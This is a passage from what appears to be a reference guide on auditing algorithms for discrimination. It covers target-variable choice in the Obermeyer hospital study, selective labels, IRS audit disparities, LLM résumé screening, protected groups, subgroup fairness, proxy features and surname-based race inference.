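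The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital had a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The software did not use race as an input. Its target was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

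Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. The program looked fair on costs, since at the median score Black patients' later costs were $5,147 and white patients' were $4,995. But it didn't look fair on health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia at the same score.

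Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so the likely reasons include transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient.

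To show how large the bias was, they simulated a programme with no health gap at the cut-off. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this with the next pair until the two patients were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

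That rise measures the disparity, but it doesn't show what a model with a better target would achieve. The swaps relied on patients' actual health, which isn't available to a model in advance, and they only moved Black patients in and white patients out. A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

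| Target of the new model | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total costs with chronic conditions as the target nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The selected patients also accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a programme that exists partly to save money. The manufacturer's choice of total costs seemed reasonable, and the wider industry had made it too. All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

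Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band. The difference was not statistically significant in the reported test.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the target with an index of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

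Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness, the study understates the gap.

### A procedure for checking the target

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned this method into a procedure for organisations. They call the construct the "ideal target" and the target variable the "actual target", and they count a system as biased if two people with the same score have different needs depending on their group. In the terms of this reference, an auditor would proceed as follows:

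1. List the systems in use. Include anything that gives a decision-maker a number, even a simple points scale. Interview staff, and search databases for column names that contain words such as "score", "risk" or "index".
2. Write down the target variable. "It predicts risk" is not an answer. In the *Playbook*'s example, the auditor finds the answer, next year's costs, only in the vendor's promotional material.
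3. Write down the construct. Ask which decision the score informs and what the decision-maker would ideally want to know about each person.
4. Compare the two and say why the gap might differ between groups. Start with the systems where that risk is highest.
5. Check the target variable. At each level of the score, do the groups have the same average outcome? A failure here is a reason to suspect bias, but a pass does not rule out label choice bias.
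6. Chart the construct. Put the score on the horizontal axis, in tenths or hundredths, and the average of the best available measure of the construct on the vertical axis, with a separate line and error margins for each group. If the lines diverge, one group has to be worse off to get the same score. Test the difference at the cut-off that triggers the decision.
7. Repeat the chart with other measures of the construct, since each has its own flaws.
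8. Retrain the model on a target closer to the construct, keep everything else the same, and draw the charts again. If no such target exists in the data, the operator has to collect one. If that fails too, it should suspend the system.

Finally, the operator should document both targets and set a date for repeating the check.

The *Playbook* gives several examples of gaps between construct and target. A clinic that wants to know who will skip an appointment by choice may train a model on all missed appointments, including those of patients who had no way to get there. A model meant to predict the onset of a disease may instead predict whether a billing code appears, which also depends on the patient's doctor and insurance.

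Steps 3 and 6 can take a lot of work. One hospital suspected that its emergency triage index favoured white patients because it partly reflects the resources a patient is likely to use. Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records. The index caught more of these conditions in white patients than in Black patients. They concentrated on missed cases because a delay can be fatal, while an unnecessary first look at a patient does little harm.

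The procedure depends on a sound measure of the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach offer tests for judging one. They distinguish reliability (the measure gives similar results when repeated) from validity (it captures the construct). They divide validity into seven parts, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to language models that act as judges. The right-hand column of the table below applies the seven parts to medical costs, with figures from the hospital study.

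| Test | Question | Medical cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, sick people tend to cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover all of the construct? | No, it omits illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Broadly, but with equal numbers of chronic conditions Black patients cost $1,801 less |
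| Discriminant validity | Does it also capture something else? | Yes, access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Partly: the top patients in the cost model had 10.5% of active chronic conditions, against 14.8% in the health model |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | Weakly: Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average but only 12% higher costs |
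| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Black patients have to be sicker to get the same help |

Cost does best on face validity and overall agreement with other measures, the tests most developers would probably think to run. An auditor should run the convergent and predictive tests separately for each group, because a measure can agree well with health across all patients and still be too low for one group.

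### People without a label

Many systems have labels only for people whom an earlier decision selected for investigation or approved. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. A benefits agency learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if it investigates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant prevents the outcomes that a risk score is supposed to predict.

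Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem of selective labels for machine learning in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

Such records can be misleading. In a hypothetical benefits agency, groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, and 100 people in each group commit fraud. Investigators open cases in group A only when they have strong grounds, but open them much more readily in group B.

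| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants investigated | 100 | 300 |
| Fraud found | 40 | 60 |
| Fraud that nobody investigated | 60 | 40 |
| Fraud rate if everyone else counts as honest | 4% | 6% |
| Fraud rate among those investigated | 40% | 20% |
| True fraud rate | 10% | 10% |

Treating uninvestigated claimants as honest makes group B appear to commit more fraud, while dropping them from the data makes group A appear to commit twice as much as group B. Both conclusions are wrong, and a developer can't detect the error from the records alone. A model trained either way may carry the error into the next round of investigations, which will produce the next set of labels.

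Without fraud labels, the auditor can still calculate that the agency investigated 10% of group A and 30% of group B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about comparing acceptance rates. The missing labels matter when the auditor asks how often the system is wrong about each group, or whether the difference in investigation rates reflects a difference in fraud.

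The cleanest remedy is to investigate a random sample. If the agency investigated 200 randomly chosen people from each group, it would expect to find about 20 cases of fraud in each, a rate of 10% with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But most of these people are honest, and an investigation is a burden on them. In lending, the equivalent is to approve some applicants whom the bank would normally reject, and the bank bears the losses.

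Without a random sample, the auditor can still calculate bounds on each group's fraud rate. Group A's rate is 4% if none of its 900 uninvestigated people committed fraud, and 94% if all of them did. The same calculation for group B gives 6% to 76%. Ranges this wide are of little use, so the auditor could make the modest assumption that uninvestigated people are no more likely to have committed fraud than investigated people. The ranges then narrow to 4% to 40% for group A and 6% to 20% for group B. They still overlap, so the auditor should report that the records can't show which group commits more fraud.

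*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends this approach to assessing whether a model makes the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Its method requires the analyst to make the same assumption about the missing labels for the model and for the alternatives. Otherwise, an operator could make its own model look better by choosing a more favourable assumption for it than for the alternatives.

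Another option is to fill in the missing labels with a second model's predictions. Such corrections usually assume that the recorded characteristics explain who got a label, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls selection on observables. The assumption fails if investigators acted on something they saw or heard but didn't record. It is least safe for the groups at greatest risk, because past decisions may have left them out of the labelled data almost entirely.

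Outcome data from outside the decision process can replace some of this guesswork. One organisation in the *Playbook* wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar. Some patients had no blood sugar test on record because they had never been able to see a doctor. A common method would have treated all untested patients as if their levels were low. The organisation instead trained its model only on patients with a test result, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predictions. Early results pointed disproportionately to patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The kits are essential because they check whether a pattern learned from tested patients holds for untested ones.

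### Which kind of unpaid tax?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already has a large random sample, which is unusual. Each year it examines some randomly chosen tax returns, nearly line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 of these examinations to find out why the agency's ordinary audits select Black taxpayers at such a disproportionate rate.

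They first measured the disparity in about 148 million returns, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was almost as large among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Computers select most audits of these claimants, and race is not an input.

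Differences in total underpayment did not explain the gap, because among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, Black claimants still faced more audits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked at what the IRS was trying to find. Public documents describe its main selection program for these claimants as a search for people who claim credits they are not entitled to. People can also underpay tax by hiding income.

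The random examinations supplied labels for both targets, so the two could be compared directly. Elzayn and colleagues simulated selection under each target and kept the overall audit rate for credit claimants at 1.45%. They also simulated perfect foresight, in which the IRS knows the true amounts in advance.

| How the IRS selects credit claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
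|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, perhaps partly because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child. Such errors lead to large corrections to credits. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black.

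Part of the gap in audit rates comes from prediction. With perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits, the audit rate for Black taxpayers would be 1.08 percentage points higher than the rate for others, but using predictions widens the gap to 1.75 points. The IRS uses birth certificates to check claims for children, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father. The target is unevenly distributed between the groups, and it is also harder to predict for Black taxpayers, which is the problem Barocas and Selbst describe.

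The IRS selection method is confidential, so the simulations can only approximate it. But the simulation based on predicted credits closely matches the real audit rates, which makes the explanation fairly convincing. Elzayn and colleagues also checked other years from 2010 to 2018 and found similar disparities.

Changing the target would make audits more expensive on average. Auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Claimants with such income would rise from 3% to 93% of those selected. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants with its current staff.

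This dispute differs from the one over hospital costs. Nobody at the hospital made it their main aim to help expensive patients instead of sick ones. But a tax authority could sincerely care more about wrongly paid credits than about hidden income, and then its target would match its construct. An auditor can't settle that choice by measurement, but can report how each option affects each group and check whether anyone imposed the choice. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put credits first.

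### What does a language model predict about an applicant?

An employer can now paste a job description and a résumé into a general-purpose language model and ask for a score out of 100. The developer trained the model to continue text and to give answers that people or automated graders prefer. Nobody trained it on which applicants turned out to be good at the job. The employer's instructions name a construct, such as "suitability", but there is no target variable and no labels. The auditor can still calculate selection rates by group, but has to supply an outcome to compare the scores with before saying whether they are wrong, and for whom.

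Recruiters' past decisions are the easiest target to obtain, but they are a poor one because a model that agrees with biased recruiters would score well.

The employer's written requirements are better, and several recent studies use them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gives models pairs of artificial résumés and counts how often they pick the better-qualified candidate. The models sometimes failed to, especially when the two candidates were similar, which is probably common among real applicants. Some of these failures were refusals to choose between unequal candidates. Results also depended on which language model had written the résumés, so an auditor should use more than one model to write them.

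*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) starts from a single résumé and removes one, two or three required qualifications, which should lower the score, or adds the same number of preferred ones, which should raise it. The test covers six forms of judgement, including a yes-or-no decision, a coarse grade, a score out of 100, a rubric and a choice between two résumés. The form matters to an audit because it is part of what the employer is measuring. The problem statement should therefore record the exact instructions, the scale and the version of the model, since changing any of them could change which applicants pass.

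A model can respond correctly to qualifications and still be unreliable. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changes how a résumé presents a candidate's experience without changing the candidate's competence. Of the six small open models tested, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on the paper's validity measure, at 0.781, but higher validity did not guarantee stable decisions when only the presentation changed. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones, so their scores are little evidence of how the best current models would perform. The distinction between validity and stability still matters for a discrimination audit, because groups may present the same experience differently.

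All of these tests take the job requirements as given. If a requirement has little to do with the work, a model that applies it perfectly will pass the test but still reject good applicants. To check whether the requirements relate to the work, the employer has to track the people it hires and compare their performance with their scores. That brings back the problems of biased ratings and selective labels, since nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could partly address these problems if it filled a small share of its vacancies by lottery among applicants who meet the minimum standard, regardless of their scores.

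## Which groups should be compared?

Everyone a system scores belongs to many groups, defined by sex, age, origin, health, income and other attributes. An auditor can't compare all of them and has to justify a shorter list. Auditors usually start with the attributes protected by the law that governs the decision, because a discrimination claim needs a disparity on one of those grounds.

### The grounds in US and EU law

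The grounds on which discrimination is illegal depend on the country and, in the United States, on the kind of decision. For employment, the federal regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), lists them in *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* For lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) quotes the list in the statute. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) summarises two EU directives from 2000. The summary includes nationality, which both directives exclude. The EU bans sex discrimination through separate directives.

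| Ground | US employment law | US credit law | EU directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes, at work and beyond it |
| Sex | Yes, including pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | At work |
| Age | 40 and over | Any age at which a person can sign a contract | At work, any age |
| Disability | Yes | Not listed | At work |
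| Genetic information | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Marital status | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Income from public assistance | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

Each law's list of protected groups leaves some people out. A 38-year-old whom a US employer rejects as too old has no federal claim, though some states protect younger workers, according to the North Carolina Office of State Human Resources' *Types of Discrimination*. US credit law doesn't list disability, but the Fair Housing Act does for mortgages, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The EU directive on age discrimination covers only work, so an older borrower charged a higher interest rate because of age has to rely on national law.

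None of these lists includes poverty. US credit law comes closest because it protects borrowers who live on public assistance, but it doesn't protect those whose wages are equally low.

### Adding groups that the law leaves out

An auditor who applies an ethical standard can add such groups, choosing them according to the harm suspected in the problem statement. Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, retell a case from Xerox. The company wanted to predict which call-centre applicants would soon quit, and found that commuting distance, an input it was considering, was strongly tied to poverty. If the model used that input, an audit by race and sex alone could overlook poor applicants, whom the model was most likely to shut out.

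The auditor then needs a definition of the added group that they can apply to the available data, such as household income below a stated line. The report should present the result separately from those for the legally protected grounds, so that the client doesn't mistake a gap by income for a legal violation. Morse and colleagues include socioeconomic status in a list of legally protected features, but it appears in none of the federal lists above. A gap by income may still matter legally, because if most low-income applicants share an ethnic origin, it may be the first sign of indirect discrimination by ethnicity.

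### Who assigns the category?

If an audit compares people by ethnic origin, somebody has to decide who belongs to which group. People can state their own group, an official record can supply it, or an observer can judge it from a face or a name. These sources disagree, so the audit's result depends on which one is used.

Suppose 100 applicants identify as members of a minority, and a recruiter recognises only 60 of them as such. The recruiter interviews 20% of those 60 and 40% of everyone else. If the auditor sorts people by how the recruiter sees them, the impact ratio is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. If the auditor sorts them by how they identify, the minority's interview rate is 28% (12 of the 60 plus 16 of the other 40), and the ratio is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70.

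The best source of group data therefore depends on how the harm is thought to occur. Categories assigned by an observer are suited to studying prejudice by someone who sees photographs or names. People's own answers are better when the harm comes from shared circumstances, such as where a community lives or which schools it attended. Official records are suited to a system that reads those records, but they can be out of date or record something narrower than group membership. For example, a register of countries of birth doesn't identify the locally born children of immigrants.

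### How finely should the auditor divide the groups?

US employment law puts everyone aged 40 and over in one group. Suppose a model passes 40% of applicants under 40, 120 of the 300 applicants aged 40 to 54, and 16 of the 100 aged 55 or over. The pass rate for the whole protected group is 34%, so its impact ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The ratio for people aged 55 or over is only 0.40. Broad ethnic categories can also hide similar differences within a group. An auditor should use the legal category, since a court will ask for it, and also divide it wherever there is reason to think its members fare differently.

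### What about people who didn't answer?

Many people decline to state their race or disability, and an auditor who drops them assumes that they fared like those who answered. If the model passed 40% of the 300 applicants who answered but only 20% of the 100 who declined, dropping the 100 removes the applicants with the lower selection rate. The auditor should report their number and selection rate separately. Readers won't be able to tell from these figures which group was disadvantaged, but they will know that the other results may look too favorable.

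Lenders have a further reason to compare applicants who refuse to give their race or sex with those who give it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) generally forbids a creditor to consider that refusal in any part of a credit decision.

### Against whom?

Žliobaitė describes three ways to compare several groups. An auditor can compare every pair of groups, each group with everyone outside it, or each group with one reference group, usually the majority or the most favoured group. The choice of comparison can decide whether a system passes. In this invented example, 1,000 people apply and 441 are successful.

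| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to best-treated group (B) | Ratio to majority (A) | Ratio to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the majority | 270 of 600 | 45% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| C | 111 of 300 | 37% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Group C passes the four-fifths rule when compared with the majority but fails it when compared with everyone else. Group C and the majority both fail it badly when compared with group B.

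Each reference group has a weakness. The best-treated group may be small, and its high success rate may be due to chance. If B had ten members, two more or fewer successes would greatly change every ratio in its column. "Everyone else" combines favoured and disfavoured people, so a second badly treated group lowers the rate that the first is compared with. The majority's rate is stable, but the majority may not be the group that benefits.

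Some auditors divide a group's selection rate by that of the whole population, which includes the group itself. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, say that the result typically differs little from dividing by the rate for everyone else, especially when the group is small. The choice does matter for a large group such as Group C, whose ratio to the overall rate of 44.1% is 0.84, which would turn its fail into a pass.

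After talking to legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest disparity among all the comparisons. That stops an operator from choosing a reference group that makes the disparity look small, but the largest of many noisy figures will tend to overstate the problem. It seems better to name one main reference group in advance, explain the choice, and also report the ratios for the other comparisons.

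### When each attribute looks fair and the combination doesn't

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a disparity that no single attribute reveals. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. With 100 people in each combination of race and gender, the results are as follows.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Both sexes |
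|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit can find an impact ratio of 1.0 both by race and by sex even when the system selects no Black women and no white men. If the four groups are equal in size, exact parity on both attributes always means that Black women and white men have the same selection rate, and so do Black men and white women.

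Real disparities are probably small gaps on each attribute that add up. If four groups are the same size and a model selects 50% of white men, 45% of white women, 45% of Black men and 35% of Black women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.84 by race and 0.84 by sex. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the ratio of Black women's selection rate to white men's is 0.70.

Developers who repair a model for one attribute at a time can still leave it unfair to groups defined by combinations of attributes. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 study by Kearns and co-authors found that common repair methods often met the fairness target for each attribute but left substantial violations for combinations.

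### Subgroup fairness

Checking every conceivable subgroup is impossible in principle. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong. They therefore restrict the search to subgroups that a fairly simple rule on the protected attributes can describe, and require each one to satisfy:

(group's share of the population) × (gap between the group's selection rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

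The auditor chooses the tolerance γ. A version for false positives (people the system wrongly flags or approves) applies the same test only to people whose true label is negative.

Multiplying a group's gap by its share of the population keeps random noise in tiny groups from dominating the result, but it also allows a system to treat a tiny group very badly. A group that makes up 2% of the population and has a 30-point gap scores 0.006, while a group that makes up 40% and has a 2-point gap scores 0.008. With γ set at 0.007, only the larger group's gap counts as a violation, even though it is much smaller. Ferrara and colleagues cite this objection, which is serious for an audit because the smallest groups are often the reason for looking at combinations. An auditor who uses the weighted score to search should also report the unweighted gap.

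The paper's most useful idea is that an auditor can search for a mistreated subgroup by training a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the two-by-two example, a guess that ignores the attributes is right half the time, while the rule "accepted, unless a Black woman" is right 75% of the time. Any such improvement means that decisions depend on group membership, and the rule that achieves it describes the group.

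Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a standard learning problem that no known method solves quickly in every case, but ordinary methods often work in practice. The researchers used simple regression to train classifiers on a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and the classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups.

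### The price of more groups

The number of groups grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and two disability categories (disabled or not) give 60 separate groups. If the auditor also counts broader groups, such as women, or Black women of any age, there are 215. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that a data set of ordinary size, with 4,522 training examples, yielded about 228 subgroups. That left about 20 examples for each subgroup, fewer than five of them with a positive label.

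In a small group, even the rejection of every member can be statistically indistinguishable from chance. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many members of a group must be rejected before the usual 5% significance test detects a disadvantage. If the system rejects half of all people, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected. When each person has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 35 people in a row fail is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. Hiring audits run into this limit early because employers reject most applicants.

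An auditor who wants to know the selection rate of disabled women over 55 needs enough of them in the sample. Kearns and colleagues play down the statistical obstacle because the sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups doubles with each one. But their result applies to quantities averaged over the whole population, not to the rate within a single group.

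As with the hundreds of pymetrics positions, some results will be false alarms. If a system treated everyone alike, testing 228 subgroups at the 5% level would still flag about 11 of them. Comparing every pair of subgroups would require 25,878 tests.

An auditor can keep this under control by fixing the list before seeing any outcomes:

1. Include every legal ground that applies to the decision, on its own.
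2. Add a combination or an unprotected group only with a written reason, such as past complaints or an input likely to affect that group. A model that penalises gaps in employment is a reason to look at women in their thirties and forties.
3. Set a minimum group size from the expected selection rate. For a smaller group, pool several periods if the system has not changed, or print the counts without a verdict.
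4. Treat everything else as exploration. Search for subgroups in one half of the data, then test whatever turns up on the other half.

The third rule is no reason to leave small groups out of the report. If all eight deaf applicants were rejected, for example, the auditor can read their files.

### Three roles for a protected attribute

Companies often answer questions about discrimination by saying that their model doesn't use race or sex. That answer covers one of the three roles that a protected attribute can have:

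- **Model input.** The model receives the attribute and can treat two otherwise identical people differently because of it. Žliobaitė regards this as direct discrimination and opposes it, while accepting that such an input can help to prevent indirect discrimination. She has no objection to using the attribute during training if the finished model works without it.
- **Information in proxy features.** The model receives a postcode, a first name or a list of hobbies, from which it can partly reconstruct the attribute.
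- **Audit variable.** The auditor uses the attribute to sort results into groups, and the model never receives it. The experiments in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* work this way.

If a company deletes a protected attribute from all its records, the system can't use it as an input, but the proxy features remain in the data and auditors lose the variable they would use to compare groups.

### Why omission fails

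Suppose a lender approves 20% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants because of their race, giving an impact ratio of 0.33. It then replaces race with applicants' home district, approving 20% of applicants in the north and 60% in the south. If 90% of Black applicants live in the north and 90% of white applicants live in the south, the approval rates become 24% and 56%, and the ratio is 0.43. Omitting race has narrowed the gap in approval rates only from 40 to 32 percentage points.

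The best-known real case is Amazon's abandoned recruitment model, which learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Morse and colleagues recount that it marked down candidates who had attended women's colleges or belonged to women's clubs, since those entries revealed the applicant's sex. They conclude that leaving out the attribute is safe only with strong evidence that no input correlates with it, and that such evidence is rarely available.

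One suggested first check is a table of correlations between every input and every protected attribute, with caution about any value above 0.5. The table is easy to produce, but it covers only one feature at a time. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) notes that the language someone speaks at home becomes a much stronger sign of being an immigrant once the country is known. A correlation can also be strong in Atlanta but absent across Georgia, so the auditor should calculate it for the people who apply.

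Deleting every suspicious feature may make the model much less accurate. Morse and colleagues suggest that Xerox could have asked why some candidates had long commutes and collected better data on the reasons.

### When does a correlated feature count as a proxy?

Almost every interesting feature correlates at least slightly with race or sex, so an auditor who treats correlation as proof of discrimination will conclude that nearly every model discriminates. Tschantz sorts the competing definitions by what they require besides correlation. His test case is a model that predicts who will develop sickle cell anaemia from a genetic marker that is more common in some racial groups than in others.

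| What makes a feature a proxy | Is the marker a proxy for race? |
|---|---|
| It correlates with the attribute | Yes |
| It correlates with the attribute and changes the model's output | Yes |
| The model uses it because it correlates with the attribute | No, it predicts the disease directly |
| Somebody chose it in order to reach the group | Only if that was the aim |

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, count a feature as a proxy for race only if it is strongly associated with race and affects the model's output. The association must run both ways, so that the feature predicts race and race predicts the feature. They also look for proxies that the model builds internally out of several inputs. One of their examples shows why. A bank approves loans in mostly white districts only for people who strongly want one, and in mostly Black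 districts only for people who don't. If half the people in each district strongly want a loan, approval rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.0, but those people get loans only in the mostly white districts. Datta and colleagues find the pattern by reading the model. An outsider could also find it by comparing only the people who strongly want a loan, but would have to think of making that comparison.

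Even then, they leave the final decision to human judgement, since a business may have a good reason to use a proxy. Views of what is acceptable also change. They wrote in 2017 that US law did not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, but California and other states have since banned discrimination over hairstyles associated with race.

US credit regulation now applies the narrowest test. Under the 2026 CFPB rule, neutral criteria count as discrimination only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. NCLC reports that fair-housing campaigners have asked a federal court to strike the rule down. Requiring intention is poorly suited to machine learning, because a trained model will use postcode if it improves predictions, even if nobody decided that postcode should stand in for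 race.

Tschantz finds no firm cut-off between proxies and other features, and thinks the case for calling a feature a proxy grows with the strength of the links. An auditor can measure most of those links. One test is to give everybody the same average value for a feature and run the model again. In the two-district example, giving all applicants the same district closes the gap entirely. This test would miss the bank that masks its proxy, because that bank has no gap in approvals. Another test is to retrain the model with race included and check whether it relies less on the postcode, though the result is unreliable when race and postcode are nearly interchangeable.

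For each suspect feature, the auditor should write down how well it predicts the protected attribute, how much it changes the score, how much the gap between groups shrinks without it, and why the developer included it. A court or regulator can then apply its own definition to the same evidence.

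## How can groups be compared when their members are not recorded?

An operator's files often don't show who belongs to the groups an auditor has chosen to compare. Most operators know a person's age and sex, but ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are harder to get. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of these "special categories" of data, which don't include age or gender.

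In the United States, the rules on asking applicants their race depend on the type of credit. Mortgage lenders may record an applicant's race. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but they cannot require applicants to state it. They may ask applicants to give it voluntarily if they use the answer only to check their own compliance.

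Even where an operator is allowed to ask people which group they belong to, many won't answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that US health plans lack race data on most of their members. Collecting the data is expensive, and people fear that someone will use their answers to discriminate against them.

### Four ways to fill the gap

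| Route | Accuracy | Legality | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Good for those who answer | Varies by country and product | The people who refuse may have fared differently, and the operator now holds a sensitive file |
| Link records to official statistics | High where the state keeps a population register, but only for the register's categories | Needs an office with the power to link records; the operator sees only totals | Delay, and no figures for very small groups |
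| Infer from name and address | Useful for large groups, poor for individuals | US regulators have used it; in the EU, an inferred ethnic origin is probably sensitive data too | The estimated disparity can be far too high or too low |
| Test with constructed profiles | High for the one difference tested | Needs no real person's sensitive data | Misses most indirect discrimination |

Asking people which groups they belong to is the simplest method, and the only one that records how they see themselves. However, many people may not answer, and the response rate among the pymetrics applicants was low. More applicants may answer if an independent body asks them after the decision, because they then have less reason to fear the consequences.

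An auditor using constructed profiles submits invented applications that differ in one respect, such as a name typical of one ethnic group. If the results differ, the name caused the difference. But a system can pass this test and still do great harm. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to score their risk of misusing a grant. Two invented students who differed only in name would have received the same score. Yet the agency's profile flagged students with a non-European migration background twice as often as students of Dutch origin, because the two groups differed in education and distance. An auditor could invent students typical of each group, but would first need data on what is typical.

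### Surname geocoding

When nobody can ask or link, US auditors usually infer race from names and addresses, as the study of US tax audits did. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that place. Census data supply both. Here is an invented example for one applicant.

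| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the applicant's surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Group members who live in the neighbourhood, per 100,000 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability (product divided by the total of 4.0) | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |

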